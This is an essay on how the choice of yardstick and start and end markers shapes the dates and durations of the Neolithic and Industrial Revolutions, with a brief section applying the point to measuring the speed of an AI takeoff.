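# Dating the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and what it means for measuring the speed of an AI takeoff

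## What has to be decided before a revolution can be dated

Writers often compare the possible effects of artificial intelligence with those of the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution, in which they took up coal-powered machinery. These comparisons tend to be about speed, but historians and archaeologists disagree about when each revolution began, how long it lasted and whether it was sudden at all. Much of the disagreement is over periodization, the choice of where each period of the past begins and ends.

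The change from foraging for wild plants and animals to farming began in southwest Asia roughly 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, and separately in other parts of the world. The first farmers of southwest Asia grew wheat, barley and lentils and kept sheep, goats, cattle and pigs. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe called this change the Neolithic Revolution. According to a footnote in *The V. Gordon Childe Memorial Lecture*, he was using the phrase from the mid-1920s. He first set out his full scheme of Neolithic, urban and industrial revolutions in 1936, according to *The Invention of Prehistory and the Rediscovery of Europe*.

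In *Man Makes Himself* (1936), Childe modelled his revolutions on the industrial one and took his test for a revolution from it. A change in how people get their living qualifies if their numbers rise enough to leave "an upward kink in the population curve", however long the change takes. He described the steps themselves as gradual, and in *The Urban Revolution* (1950) he told readers not to take the word to mean "a sudden violent catastrophe". He could hardly have measured the speed in 1936, since radiocarbon dating did not yet exist and he regarded any date before 3000 BC as a guess. He had no counts of Neolithic people either, so he inferred the kink from their remains. Archaeologists had found several hundred times as many skeletons from Europe's New Stone Age as from its Old Stone Age, although the New Stone Age lasted 3,000 years at most, less than a hundredth as long. The difference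 suggests a jump in population but probably overstates it, because older bones are less likely to survive and farmers who built tombs left their dead where archaeologists would find them.

The Industrial Revolution was the change to mechanized, coal-powered industry and sustained economic growth. It happened first in Britain, conventionally between about 1760 and 1830. The name came into general English use through Arnold Toynbee, an Oxford lecturer whose *Lectures on The Industrial Revolution in England* appeared in 1884, after his death. *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (Coleman, 1989) traced the term back to French writers of the 1820s and 1830s, who were drawing a parallel with their country's political revolutions, and then to Friedrich Engels, who argued in the 1840s that an industrial revolution had created the English working class.

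Toynbee looked at the rules of economic life, whereas Childe counted people. For Toynbee, the essence of the revolution was "the substitution of competition for the medieval regulations" that had governed how people produced and shared out wealth. Machines, factories and the enclosure of common land matter in his account mainly because they broke up an old order, which he believed had lasted until 1760. He also used "revolution" to mean something violent, and described the years that followed as "as disastrous and as terrible as any through which a nation ever passed".

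### Yardstick, start, end and place

Measuring how long a revolution took requires four choices, and most disagreements over dates involve at least one of them.

A historian has to choose a yardstick, the quantity whose change they want to date. Toynbee chose economic regulation, which gave him a starting date of 1760. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses productivity, whose growth is the part of output growth that more labour, land or capital does not explain. It finds no productivity growth in England before 1600 and steady growth from then on. The two starting dates for England are 160 years apart, but they don't contradict each other because they mark changes in different quantities.

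A start marker is the observable event or threshold at which the transition begins. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but his firm did not make an engine for a cotton mill until 1785, at Papplewick in Nottinghamshire. Toynbee dated the introduction of the factory system to 1785, partly because of that engine and partly because Richard Arkwright's patent on a spinning machine expired that year. Someone else could defend 1769, which is earlier by nearly a quarter of the revolution's conventional length.

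An end marker is the event or threshold at which the transition is complete. If the transition is measured by the move of people off the land, one possible end marker is less than 30 per cent of the population in farming. Toynbee puts the agricultural share of Great Britain's population at 35 per cent in 1811, 33 per cent in 1821 and 28 per cent in 1831, so this marker falls in the 1820s. An equally reasonable marker, two people in three living in towns, puts the end much closer to 1881, the year for which Toynbee reports that share.

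The date of a revolution depends on the place, because changes do not arrive everywhere at once. Between 1700 and 1750 the population of England and Wales grew by 17 or 18 per cent, on the estimates Toynbee used, while that of Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, grew by 78 per cent. A historian who looked for Childe's kink in Lancashire would find it before the usual start date of the Industrial Revolution. The problem is larger for the Neolithic. The archaeologist Glyn Daniel pointed out in a preface to the fourth edition of Childe's book that farming might have arisen independently in several parts of the world, which would mean several Neolithic revolutions, each with its own start and end. The time from the first farmers in southwest Asia to the last foragers to take up farming in northern Europe measures how long farming took to spread across a continent. The people of any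 one valley may have changed their way of life much faster or much more slowly.

### First appearance, fastest change and general adoption

Even after we agree on a yardstick and a place, a new technique has at least three possible dates. Svizzero (2017), in *How the Neolithic Revolution Has Unfolded*, sets out the sequence that economists use: invention, when someone first has the idea; innovation, when people first put it into practice; and diffusion, its spread from first use to general use. These dates can be decades apart. Toynbee dates the self-acting cotton-spinning mule to 1792, but mill owners did not bring it into use until Richard Roberts improved it in 1825. A history of inventions would therefore date the mule about a generation earlier than a history of spinners' daily work.

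A revolution can also be dated by the steepest part of its rise, which usually falls between first appearance and general adoption. Walt Rostow's take-off, a short burst that starts sustained industrial growth, marks a change of pace in this way. The steepest part can come long after the beginning. In Toynbee's figures for English population, growth quickened after 1751 but was fastest sixty years later, in the decade from 1811 to 1821.

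Svizzero doubts that the early dates mean much, at least for farming. People at Ohalo II, a campsite 23,000 years old, were probably eating wild cereals. Later foragers weeded and watered the plants they liked, and people knew how to harvest, thresh and grind before anyone sowed a field. He notes that the archaeologist David Harris divided the path from foraging to farming into four stages in 1989 and three in 2007. Svizzero argues that because the process was continuous, the boundaries between stages are conventions and it is futile to look for a moment of invention.

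The boundaries of a revolution are conventions, but a date can still be wrong under a given convention. Archaeologists might adopt the rule, for instance, that farming has begun at a site when half the grain there comes from domesticated plants, and then dig to find out when the site met it. Problems arise when people leave the rule unstated, or choose it after seeing which date it yields.

What there is to date also depends on how farming began and spread, a dispute Svizzero calls the diffusion controversy. One view is that people in a single core area domesticated a package of crops and animals quickly and deliberately, and others copied them. The other is that people in many places adapted to plants and animals that were slowly changing under their care, so each group partly reinvented farming. Svizzero takes the second view, based on evidence from ancient crops and animal bones. If he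 is right, first appearance and diffusion overlap and can't be cleanly separated.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Many claims about speed are given as growth rates, which are easier to compare when converted to doubling times. A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 2 per cent a decade gains 2 in the first decade, 2.04 in the second, and slightly more each decade after that, because each gain enlarges the base for the next. It reaches 200 in about 35 decades, compared with 50 if it gained only 2 every decade.

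The usual shortcut, which Marginal Revolution University's *The Rule of 70* teaches to economics students, is to divide 70 by the percentage growth rate. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity grew by 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860:

- 70 ÷ 2 = 35 decades, or about 350 years
- 70 ÷ 5 = 14 decades, or about 140 years

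Over a sixty-year life, the slower rate would have raised productivity by about an eighth and the faster one by about a third. But the two centuries of slower growth added nearly 50 per cent in total, while the five decades of faster growth added only about 28 per cent. Someone who defines a revolution as a large accumulated gain is therefore likely to focus on the long period from 1600, rather than the years after 1800, when the pace changed.

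The same calculation with Toynbee's population figures gives a much sharper break. England had no census before 1801, so the earlier rows are based on estimates. The doubling times below use exact compounding because the rule of 70 is less accurate at higher growth rates.

| Period | Population growth per decade | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1751 | 3% at most | about 230 years or more |
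| 1751–1781 | 6% | about 120 years |
| 1781–1791 | 9% | about 80 years |
| 1791–1801 | 11% | about 66 years |
| 1801–1811 | 14% | about 53 years |
| 1811–1821 | 18% | about 42 years |

The doubling time of productivity fell from 350 years to 140, while that of population fell from at least 230 years to 42. The Industrial Revolution was therefore much more abrupt by Childe's measure, population, than by the economists' measure, productivity.

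Childe drew his population curve on a linear scale, where even steady growth of 5 per cent a decade curves upward because each decade's increase is larger than the last. An upward bend is therefore evidence of a revolution in his sense only if the growth rate itself rose, as it did in Toynbee's table.

### AI takeoff and the problem of hindsight

AI takeoff is the transition from AI with limited influence to AI that transforms or dominates the world. Writers define its beginning and end differently, but they care about its duration for much the same reason. A longer takeoff would give people more time to notice what is happening, test the systems and respond.

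The choice of markers has practical consequences. If a takeoff is dated from the first appearance of a powerful system inside a laboratory, outsiders may learn of it only after part of the available time has passed. If it is dated from general adoption, the same takeoff will look shorter, and the months when people could most easily have changed course may fall before the start date.

Toynbee and Childe knew how their revolutions had turned out, which anyone choosing markers for AI does not. Historians regard that knowledge as a hazard as well as a help. *Teleology, Discontinuity and World History* (Pomeranz, 2013) gives the example of horse transport. Steam power eventually led to its decline, but in the short run railways brought far more goods and passengers to stations, and all of them had to be carted to and from the train. Between 1870 and 1900 the population of ten large American cities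 doubled while the number of teamsters, the men who drove the carts, more than quadrupled. The boom lasted into the 1920s. A historian who wrote that teamsters in 1900 knew their trade was dying would be reading the outcome back into the past, since a teamster who judged the railway by its effect on his own business would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where transport was heading.

Britons who lived through industrialization had similar trouble. Corfield (2014), in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions*, collected their remarks on the changes. In 1728 Daniel Defoe wrote of a "Revolution of Trade" that he traced back to the sixteenth century. In 1807 the poet Robert Southey, posing as a Spanish visitor, listed canals, faster travel, the steam engine and a London twice its former size, all since 1760. These observers were sure that something large was under way, but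 they agreed on no single start date and used "revolution" freely for the sum of many small changes. Corfield concludes that a language of industrial revolution existed in Britain long before Toynbee, whereas Coleman thinks the concept was virtually unknown there in the 1840s. Corfield's examples show that people noticed the changes and had a word for them, but not that anyone saw one event with a beginning and an end, which is what Coleman says was missing.

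Later generations defined the Industrial Revolution, and they kept changing the definition. According to Coleman, most writers from the 1890s to the 1950s saw it as a social catastrophe. By the 1980s British politicians were celebrating it as a triumph of enterprise, while economic historians with new growth statistics were reducing it to a slow evolution. Toynbee had told his students that they needed some principle for selecting facts and could find no better one than the social problems of their own day, provided they pursued the facts for their own sake. That advice partly explains why Toynbee, who was troubled by poverty and unrestrained competition, chose competition as his criterion.

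Pomeranz holds that no single scheme of periods is adequate, so he does not think historians can solve this problem by finding the one correct timescale. He asks them to justify the timescale they use for a given question, and not to change it without noticing when they move from one region to another. A comparison between farming and AI can go wrong in the same way. A writer could easily time the Neolithic Revolution from the first sown field to the last converted forager, time AI from one laboratory result to the next, and report the difference as a difference in speed.

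## When farming began, and when it had taken over

Most dates for the start of farming in southwest Asia rest on burnt fragments of wheat and barley ears. As a wild ear ripens, its central stalk breaks at each joint and drops the grain in small barbed packets called spikelets, which work their way into the soil. A domesticated ear stays whole until someone threshes it, so the plant depends on people to sow its seed. Wild joints come apart cleanly and leave a smooth scar, whereas threshing tears domesticated joints and leaves a rough one. The scars survive charring, and archaeobotanists, who study plant remains from archaeological sites, count the smooth and rough ones under a microscope.

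The non-shattering ear can't date the first sowing, because people may sow and tend wild plants for some time before the plants change. Archaeobotanists call this phase pre-domestication cultivation, and they disagree mainly about whether it lasted a few human generations or several thousand years.

### The case for a rapid change

Hillman and Davies, in *Proporcions de domesticació mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, a 1991 paper in Catalan, worked out how quickly ordinary harvesting could turn a wild cereal into a domesticated one. In 1974 they marked out square-metre plots in stands of half-ripe wild einkorn, an early kind of wheat, in two mountain areas of Turkey. They gathered the grain in several ways and counted the spikelets they collected and those that fell to the ground. Cutting with a sickle or pulling plants up by the roots shook the ripe ears apart,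 and the harvesters recovered only about 40 per cent of the wild-type spikelets. From non-shattering ears they recovered nearly everything. (They used cultivated emmer, another early wheat, for this half of the comparison, since non-shattering plants are too rare in wild stands to measure.)

Suppose a farmer sows next year's field from that harvest. The ratio of non-shattering to wild-type plants rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5, every year. If non-shattering plants start at one in a million, they make up about 99 in every 100 after 20 harvests, because 2.5 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 90 million. A farmer who cuts the crop greener loses fewer wild-type spikelets, which slows the change. If the wild type loses only 10 per cent of its spikelets at each harvest, the change takes nearly 200 years. Hillman and Davies thought the slower figures might be more realistic, since cutting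 early saves grain.

Farmers could have domesticated cereals without intending to. Hillman and Davies estimated that one wild plant in two to four million had a non-shattering ear, which a farmer would hardly have spotted among thousands of unripe ears that were also still whole. People could have begun to choose such plants deliberately once they made up a few per cent of the field. A family that got a quarter of its calories from cereals would have sown about one or two hectares of wheat, enough to produce the first non-shattering mutant within a season.

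The result depends heavily on how people harvested. Many foragers prefer to beat ripe ears into a basket, which yields the most grain per hour of work. Beating leaves the non-shattering ears standing, so it favours the wild type. Cutting a completely green crop favours neither type. Old fields also fill up with fallen wild seed, and a farmer who kept resowing them could slow the change or prevent it. Hillman and Davies accepted that some early farmers might have grown wild-type cereals indefinitely, until they got domesticated seed from elsewhere.

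Their measurements were also preliminary, as they admitted. They had few plots and used a metal sickle. When they tried to repeat the work in Cardiff with flint blades, a wet summer stopped the ears from shattering, and the next year they sowed too late and the wild einkorn produced no ears. The experiments show that domestication was possible within 20 to 200 years, but they are much weaker evidence that it happened that quickly.

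In *Breaking Ground*, Gopher, Lev-Yadun and Abbo (2022) argue for a "core area, one event" model, in which people domesticated eight founder crops (three cereals, four legumes and flax) in a single area about 300 kilometres across, in what is now southeastern Turkey and northern Syria. They date the event to about 10,500 years ago (8500 BCE) and allow one century for it, or two where the radiocarbon dates are poor. In their account, unlike Hillman and Davies's, people who knew plants well chose their crops on purpose. Their main evidence for the location is that only this area has the wild ancestors of all eight crops. The wild chickpea has a particularly small range, and genetic studies have traced einkorn, emmer and lentils to wild populations in or near the same area.

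Their best argument for rapid domestication comes from lentils. Only about one wild lentil seed in ten germinates in the year after it falls, and each plant produces about ten seeds. Someone who sowed 100 wild seeds would therefore harvest about 100, and have no reason to sow again. The geneticist Gideon Ladizinsky concluded that foragers must have found an unusual wild patch whose seeds germinated freely, and sowed those. On this account, domestication came before cultivation, so people did not spend centuries farming wild lentils. Field trials with wild peas also support this view.

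The lentil argument does not extend to wheat and barley. The einkorn that Hillman and Davies studied would have given a worthwhile harvest from the first year of sowing, so farmers could have gone on growing the wild form. In *When half is more than the whole*, Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022) argue that if the legumes changed quickly, there is no reason to suppose that the cereals in the same crop package changed slowly. This inference is weak because the obstacle that forces a quick change in lentils does not exist in wheat. Excavation can't directly confirm the lentil argument either, because archaeologists can't tell from a charred seed whether it would have germinated.

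### The case for a slow change

Excavators find mixtures of wild and domesticated ears at many sites, which should be rare if the cereals changed over in a century or two. Tanno and Willcox (2006), in *How fast was wild wheat domesticated?*, concluded that non-shattering (domesticated) wheat first appeared about 9,500 years ago and that shattering wheat was still common in fields 2,000 years later. According to Science News' *Early farmers took time to tame wheat*, they examined 804 fragments of wheat ears from four villages in southeastern Turkey and northern Syria. The oldest village had no domesticated wheat, the next had a little, and the two youngest had progressively more.

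Larger grains seem to have appeared before non-shattering ears were common. In the regional record summarized by Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*, many sites from 9700 to 8700 BCE have grains bigger than wild ones, but non-shattering ears become dominant only between 7500 and 6300 BCE. If large grains are a sign of cultivation, domestication took between 1,200 and 3,400 years.

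Fuller, Willcox and Allaby (2012), in *Early agricultural pathways*, used the same kind of record to argue against the core area. They found crops changing in several parts of the region at once, and earlier outside the supposed core than inside it. They also found false starts, in which people began to cultivate a plant but the attempt failed. Gopher and colleagues see the reverse in the evidence from wheat ears, with domesticated cereals appearing first in the north and later in the south. The two sides disagree partly over what counts as a sign of domestication. Fuller, Willcox and Allaby include early changes in a set of traits, while supporters of the core-area model look for the single trait that made each crop dependent on people.

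*Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication* (Allaby, Stevens and colleagues, 2017) tests whether the pace of domestication changed over time. Earlier estimates had fitted one straight line through the whole record, which assumes that people farmed in the same way for thousands of years. Allaby and colleagues converted the share of non-shattering remains at each dated site into a gene frequency, assuming that these cereals fertilize themselves 98 per cent of the time. For each pair of sites, they simulated successive plant generations to find the strength of selection that would turn the older site's frequency into the younger one's. They then linked the sites into chains, assuming that later crops descended from earlier ones nearby.

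Allaby and colleagues found that selection was weak at first and grew stronger. Non-shattering barley plants had an advantage of less than 0.2 per cent a generation early in the ninth millennium BCE and more than 0.3 per cent late in it. In the northern Levant (roughly modern Syria and southeastern Turkey), the advantage was more than 0.5 per cent. Selection on barley and the two wheats was strongest between 8500 and 7500 BCE. They connect the increase in the north with new kinds of sickle. The southern Levant (roughly modern Israel, Palestine and Jordan) shows no such increase.

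These percentages account for nearly all of the distance between the rapid and the slow view. The calculation that gave 20 harvests for Hillman and Davies gives very different answers when the advantage is small:

| Disadvantage of wild-type plants in each generation | Harvests for non-shattering plants to go from one in a million to 99 in 100 |
|---|---|
| 60% (sickle harvest of half-ripe einkorn) | about 20 |
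| 10% (greener harvest) | about 175 |
| 0.5% (barley, northern Levant, at its strongest) | about 3,700 |
| 0.3% (barley, late ninth millennium BCE) | about 6,100 |
| 0.1% (early einkorn) | about 18,400 |

The last rows also show why Allaby and colleagues place human influence on cereals so early. They took the average strength of selection at the oldest sites and ran the simulation backwards until non-shattering plants were down to one in 100,000, their assumed frequency for a new mutation. This point falls around 10,500 BCE for barley in the northern Levant. It falls around 20,000 BCE, in the last ice age, for barley in the southern Levant, and between about 18,000 and 25,600 BCE for emmer. They suggest that gathering by large numbers of people might have weakened the plants' ability to scatter seed, but they call the cause a matter of speculation and don't claim that anyone was farming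 then.

I'd be cautious about these early dates for two reasons that lie in the method.

The rule for linking sites selects the links that need the least selection and the slowest movement of people, which biases the estimates towards slow change. The simulation also treats every rough scar as the product of a non-shattering plant, although Whitlam and colleagues cite a finding that about 10 per cent of the scars on modern wild barley are rough. At a selective advantage of 0.1 per cent, a 10 per cent share of rough scars implies some 9,300 years of earlier selection, yet an untouched wild stand could have the same share. The extrapolation is also unstable. For einkorn, data from one early Syrian site, Tell Qaramel, put the start of selection near 30,000 BCE, while data from later sites put it between 14,000 and 10,000 BCE.

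### Testing the scars and the grains

The scars are less reliable than they look, because wild emmer can leave rough ones too. Emmer has two copies of its main shattering gene on different chromosomes, and a fully domesticated ear needs mutations in both. Peleg and colleagues bred wild emmer with only one of the two mutations. The top half of each ear shattered and left smooth scars, while the bottom half held together and left rough ones. They also found half-shattering ears in the wild, including in large stands on Mount Gilboa in Israel after a heatwave in April 2021.

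A single ear can therefore supply both "wild" and "domesticated" evidence, in proportions that depend on when it was harvested. An early harvest collects the whole ear, while a late one collects mostly the bottom half. Two villages that grew identical wheat could leave quite different counts of each type, as could one village in a dry year and a wet one. Peleg and colleagues add that a half-shattering plant can survive in the wild longer than a fully non-shattering one, so foragers had a better chance of noticing it and choosing it for seed.

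This means the intermediate counts can't be used to time the domestication of wheat. Rough scars from before 8500 BCE may come from wild stands, so they can't show that domestication was already under way. The change could still have been slow, since farmers could have grown half-shattering wheat for thousands of years before the second mutation spread.

Barley is harder to explain on the rapid view. According to Peleg and colleagues, barley has two shattering genes that work together, and losing either one makes the ear non-shattering, so the half-ear problem should affect it much less. Barley also has the best record of the three cereals. Allaby and colleagues have only 672 identifiable fragments of emmer in total, and 504 of einkorn. For barley, they report almost purely wild plants before 9500 BCE, up to 30 per cent non-shattering at a few sites between 9000 and 8500 BCE, and only non-shattering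 barley at some sites after 7400 BCE.

Gopher and colleagues also object that the curves combine remains from different sites, and that no single site covers the full transition. This objection does apply to barley. Allaby and colleagues agree that no known settlement lasted long enough to show the whole sequence, but note that the share of non-shattering rice remains rose gradually over 300 to 400 years at the Chinese site of Tianluoshan. Still, a smooth regional curve could hide abrupt local changes. If each village switched to domesticated seed within a generation, but villages switched at different times over two thousand years, the regional average would rise gradually. Hillman and Davies's reluctant farmers, who kept wild-type crops until better seed arrived, would produce this pattern.

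The newest evidence comes from two settlements 25 kilometres apart in the Wadi el-Hasa, a valley in southern Jordan, where Whitlam and colleagues analysed 80 samples of plant remains. People lived at Sharara around 9250 to 9200 BCE, and at el-Hemmeh from about 9400 to 8700 BCE and again from about 7500 to 7000 BCE. To tell wild emmer from domesticated emmer, Whitlam and colleagues looked at the angle of the scar in cross-section instead of relying on whether the scar was smooth or rough. The scar is flat in wild emmer and lifted away from the stalk in domesticated emmer.

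Neither of the early settlements had any lifted emmer scars, and their barley had only the small share of rough scars expected in a wild population. At el-Hemmeh, a later site, both cereals were mostly non-shattering. The emmer result is clearer than a mixed count would have been, although Whitlam and colleagues did not test how half-shattering ears look at this angle.

They also measured 228 barley grains. The average grain at Sharara was 1.91 millimetres wide and 1.25 thick, within the wild range. The average was 2.40 by 1.64 at early el-Hemmeh and 2.47 by 1.77 at the later settlement there. Most of the increase in size from Sharara to the later settlement had therefore happened by early el-Hemmeh, when the barley was still wild.

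To find out why, Whitlam and colleagues measured carbon isotopes in 143 individual cereal grains. A plant that is short of water takes up relatively more of the heavier form of carbon, so the isotopes in a grain indicate how wet its surroundings were. Larger barley grains at el-Hemmeh tended to come from wetter ground, but water accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in size. Barley at Sharara grew in wetter conditions but had smaller grains, which they attributed to a local strain adapted to dry conditions.

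The other usual explanation for large grains is tillage, since bigger seeds might do better when a farmer buries them deeper. Whitlam and colleagues tested this explanation with the weeds that grew among the cereals. Weeds of ploughed or hoed ground tend to flower for longer, because they have to recover from disturbance. Nine samples from the two early settlements contained enough weeds to use, and eight matched untilled ground. The ninth, from el-Hemmeh, fell within the range of tilled ground, but its score also overlapped with untilled stands, and it probably mixed plants from several sources. The later settlement yielded no usable samples, so we can't tell from the weeds when tillage began.

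Large grains are a poor marker of when farming began if water can produce them in wild barley. This greatly weakens the earlier case for cultivation at early el-Hemmeh, which rested partly on the site's big grains. Whitlam and colleagues still think people there may have gone beyond foraging by protecting wild stands from grazing animals and occasionally resowing them, and that larger grains encouraged them to take more care. In that case, farming began as a gradual increase in care that left little physical trace, and the 9700 BCE date loses its best-known support.

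The end marker does better on the test. El-Hemmeh had wild cereals before 8700 BCE and domesticated ones after 7500 BCE, but nobody lived there during the 1,200 years between, so how the change happened is unknown. The local cereals might have changed slowly, or farmers might have arrived from the north with domesticated seed and replaced them within a few years, so the site fits both the slow and the rapid model.

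The start of farming could be dated earlier, to the harvesting of wild cereals. Abdo, Palomo Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, studied twelve sickle blades from a settlement of about 12,000 BCE. But harvesting is not cultivation, and under the mechanism Hillman and Davies describe, it favours non-shattering plants only if people sow the harvested grain. Foragers who eat the grain instead remove those plants from the wild stand. The evidence for very early domestication is even weaker. Hillman argued that people at Tell Abu Hureyra in Syria had domesticated rye by about 11,000 BCE. According to Gopher and colleagues, the case rested on nine grains that looked domesticated. Five of them had radiocarbon dates, and two of those five were thousands of years younger.

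### When farming had taken over

The two camps agree more about when the transition ended than about when it began. Gopher and colleagues describe domestication as fast, but say that farming took a long time to become an established way of life. They accuse their opponents of confusing domestication with the establishment of farming. A defender of the slow view could accept most of this and reply that the establishment of farming should be called the revolution.

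In *Low-Level Food Production* (2001), Bruce Smith, an archaeologist at the Smithsonian Institution, gave that name to the long period between the first farming and its dominance. The term covers societies that grew some domesticated plants or kept some animals but got less than roughly 30 to 50 per cent of their calories from them. In eastern North America, people had begun to domesticate squash, sunflower and other seed plants by about 3000 BCE, but maize farming became dominant only after about 900 CE, nearly 4,000 years later. Smith saw combining hunting, fishing and gathering with a little gardening as a stable way of living, and not necessarily a step towards full farming.

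Northern China also had a long interval between the first farming and reliance on it. At Dadiwan, in the northwest, *Multiple waves of westward dry-land agriculture expansions along the East Silk Road* (2026) dates the earliest broomcorn millet to about 5900 BCE. Excavators sieved some 12,400 litres of soil from the early layers and found 41 grains. Barton and colleagues, in *Agricultural origins and the isotopic identity of domestication in northern China* (2009), used the chemistry of human and animal bones to find when millet became important in the diet there. Its use was brief and light in the early period and much heavier by about 3900 BCE. They concluded that the later farming system had developed further east and spread from there, so one community did not spend the 2,000 years between the two dates slowly improving its crop.

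For rice in the lower Yangtze valley, Allaby and colleagues put the non-shattering share below 15 per cent around 5700 BCE and at 47 per cent a thousand years later. They date the end of the process to between 4000 and 3500 BCE.

Population growth, the measure Childe used, gives another set of dates. In *When the World's Population Took Off* (2011), Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel tested for growth using the proportion of children and teenagers among the dead. Because this method doesn't rely on the number of skeletons, it avoids the problem of unequal survival that weakened Childe's comparison. A population with a high birth rate has more young people, so a larger share of its dead are young. In cemeteries from many regions this proportion rose abruptly as people took up farming, and he estimated that women were having about two more children each.

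Higher birth rates did not bring steady growth, however. *Regional population collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe* (Shennan et al., 2013) roughly estimates population from the number of radiocarbon dates in each period. After farming arrived, the population of many parts of central and northwestern Europe rose sharply and then fell. The start of the rise can be used to mark when the transition began, but population can't mark when it ended, because a later collapse can wipe out much of the gain while people go on farming.

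The last possible way to date the end of the Neolithic Revolution is by farming's spread to other regions. Farming reached southeastern Europe about 6500 BCE, two thousand years after the core-area date for domestication. Gopher and colleagues cite ancient DNA showing that farming populations had taken over Spain by about 5500 BCE. Britain and southern Scandinavia followed around 4000 BCE. Farmers brought already domesticated crops to these places, so the spread could take a long time even if domestication had been quick.

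The choice of markers changes the length of the Neolithic Revolution from decades to more than twelve thousand years:

| What changes | Start marker | End marker | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field of einkorn, as Hillman and Davies model it | First non-shattering plant | 99% of plants non-shattering | 20 to 200 years |
| The eight founder crops, according to Gopher and colleagues | People choose wild plants to sow, about 8500 BCE | Domesticated crops in the core area | 100 to 200 years |
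| Southwest Asian cereals, steepest change | Selection strengthens, 8500 BCE | Selection weakens, 7500 BCE | 1,000 years |
| Southwest Asian cereals, by grain and ear | Larger grains, 9700 to 8700 BCE | Non-shattering ears dominant, 7500 to 6300 BCE | 1,200 to 3,400 years |
| Southwest Asian cereals, from the sickle harvesting of wild cereals at Jeftelik | About 12,000 BCE | Non-shattering ears dominant, 7500 to 6300 BCE | 4,500 to 5,700 years |
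| Barley, from the modelled start in the northern Levant | About 10,500 BCE | First sites with only non-shattering barley, about 7400 BCE | about 3,100 years |
| Barley, from the modelled start in the southern Levant | About 20,000 BCE | First sites with only non-shattering barley, about 7400 BCE | about 12,600 years |
| Diet at Dadiwan | First millet, about 5900 BCE | Millet a major food, about 3900 BCE | about 2,000 years |
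| Diet in eastern North America | First domesticated seed plants, about 3000 BCE | Maize farming dominant, after 900 CE | about 3,900 years |
| Spread of farming to Spain | Domestication in the core area, about 8500 BCE | Farmers in the majority, about 5500 BCE | about 3,000 years |
| Spread of farming to Britain | Domestication in the core area, about 8500 BCE | Arrival of farming, about 4000 BCE | about 4,500 years |

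## The British economy: a take-off around 1800 or slow growth from 1600

Britain's tax, parish and customs records are far better evidence than the first farmers left, yet historians still disagree by almost two centuries about when the British economy changed. Around 1960, a popular view was that it changed within about twenty years at the end of the eighteenth century. Economic historians have since lowered many of the growth rates behind that view, and Bouscasse and colleagues, who use productivity as their measure, date the change to 1600 instead.

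### Rostow's twenty years

The American economist Walt Rostow introduced the take-off in a 1956 article and built a theory of history around it in *The Five Stages of Growth* (Rostow, 1960). He defined it as the interval in which the old obstacles to steady growth give way and growth becomes normal. He thought it was the third of five stages that economies passed through. In the first, traditional society, limited technology put a ceiling on output per head. In the second, the preconditions for growth developed, as they did in western Europe in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. Britain was the first country to move on to the take-off. A long "drive to maturity" followed, and then an age of mass consumption.

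He expected investment to rise during that interval from about 5 per cent of national income to 10 per cent or more. A few new industries would grow very quickly, and their owners would put much of the profit back into new plant. In Britain the leading industry was cotton. The people who wanted to modernize the economy would also win out, socially and politically, over those who did not.

Suppose that £3 of new buildings and machines adds £1 to a country's yearly output. A country that invests 5 per cent of its income then grows by about 1.7 per cent a year, and one that invests 10 per cent grows by about 3.3 per cent. If the population is growing by 1.5 per cent a year, income per head hardly moves in the first country and doubles in about 40 years in the second. In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1959) admitted that defining the take-off by this rise in investment was "essentially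 tautological", since an economy that can keep investing at the higher rate is more or less bound to keep growing.

The length of the take-off was also partly a matter of definition. Because earlier industrial booms had died out, Rostow allowed about two decades for an economy to show that it could take a shock, move its investment elsewhere and start growing again. *Historical growth modelling* gives his dates for the British take-off as 1783 to 1802, with the drive to maturity lasting until 1850. Slow growth before 1783 would not count against him, because his scheme included an earlier stage for it. His claim does require investment and growth to jump in the 1780s and 1790s, and growth to stay high afterwards.

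Two years after Rostow's book, Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*, whose national income figures a generation of historians relied on. They found that growth quickened in the 1740s and then, more sharply, in the 1780s and 1790s. The second acceleration fitted Rostow's dates almost exactly. They found no break in the 1760s and 1770s, where older accounts had put the start of the revolution.

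Harley's review essay on Deane and Cole's *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959* points out that they found investment rising gradually from 1770 to 1840. If it ever jumped, it did so in the railway age, long after the first cotton mills. The book therefore supported Rostow's date for the take-off but undermined his claim that a jump in investment caused it.

Even the support for his timing was weaker than it looked. Deane and Cole had no direct record of eighteenth-century British output, so they used proxies. For farming and services, which made up nearly three-quarters of their index in 1700, they mostly assumed that output followed population. For the larger traded industries, they added together the official values of imports and exports. Their index accelerates in the 1740s because population growth did, and in the 1780s because foreign trade did. They then explained the accelerations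 by population and trade, and Harley thought this reasoning came "perilously close to circular". Their own figures for textiles were also hard to reconcile with the index. Textile output grew by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of all manufacturing more than doubled, although textiles were supposed to be leading the growth.

### How Crafts and Harley cut the growth rates

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley, who wrote that review, independently concluded that Britain had grown much more slowly than the standard figures implied. They restated the case together in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (Crafts and Harley 1992).

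One of their corrections concerned the weight of cotton in the usual index of industrial production, which came from the economist Walther Hoffmann. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010) explain in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* that Hoffmann had output figures for industries that made up only 56 per cent of the total. To cover the rest, he scaled up the weight of every industry he did have, which nearly doubled each one. These included cotton and iron, which grew far faster than the others. Hoffmann had in effect assumed that the missing industries grew as fast, on average, as the ones he had figures for.

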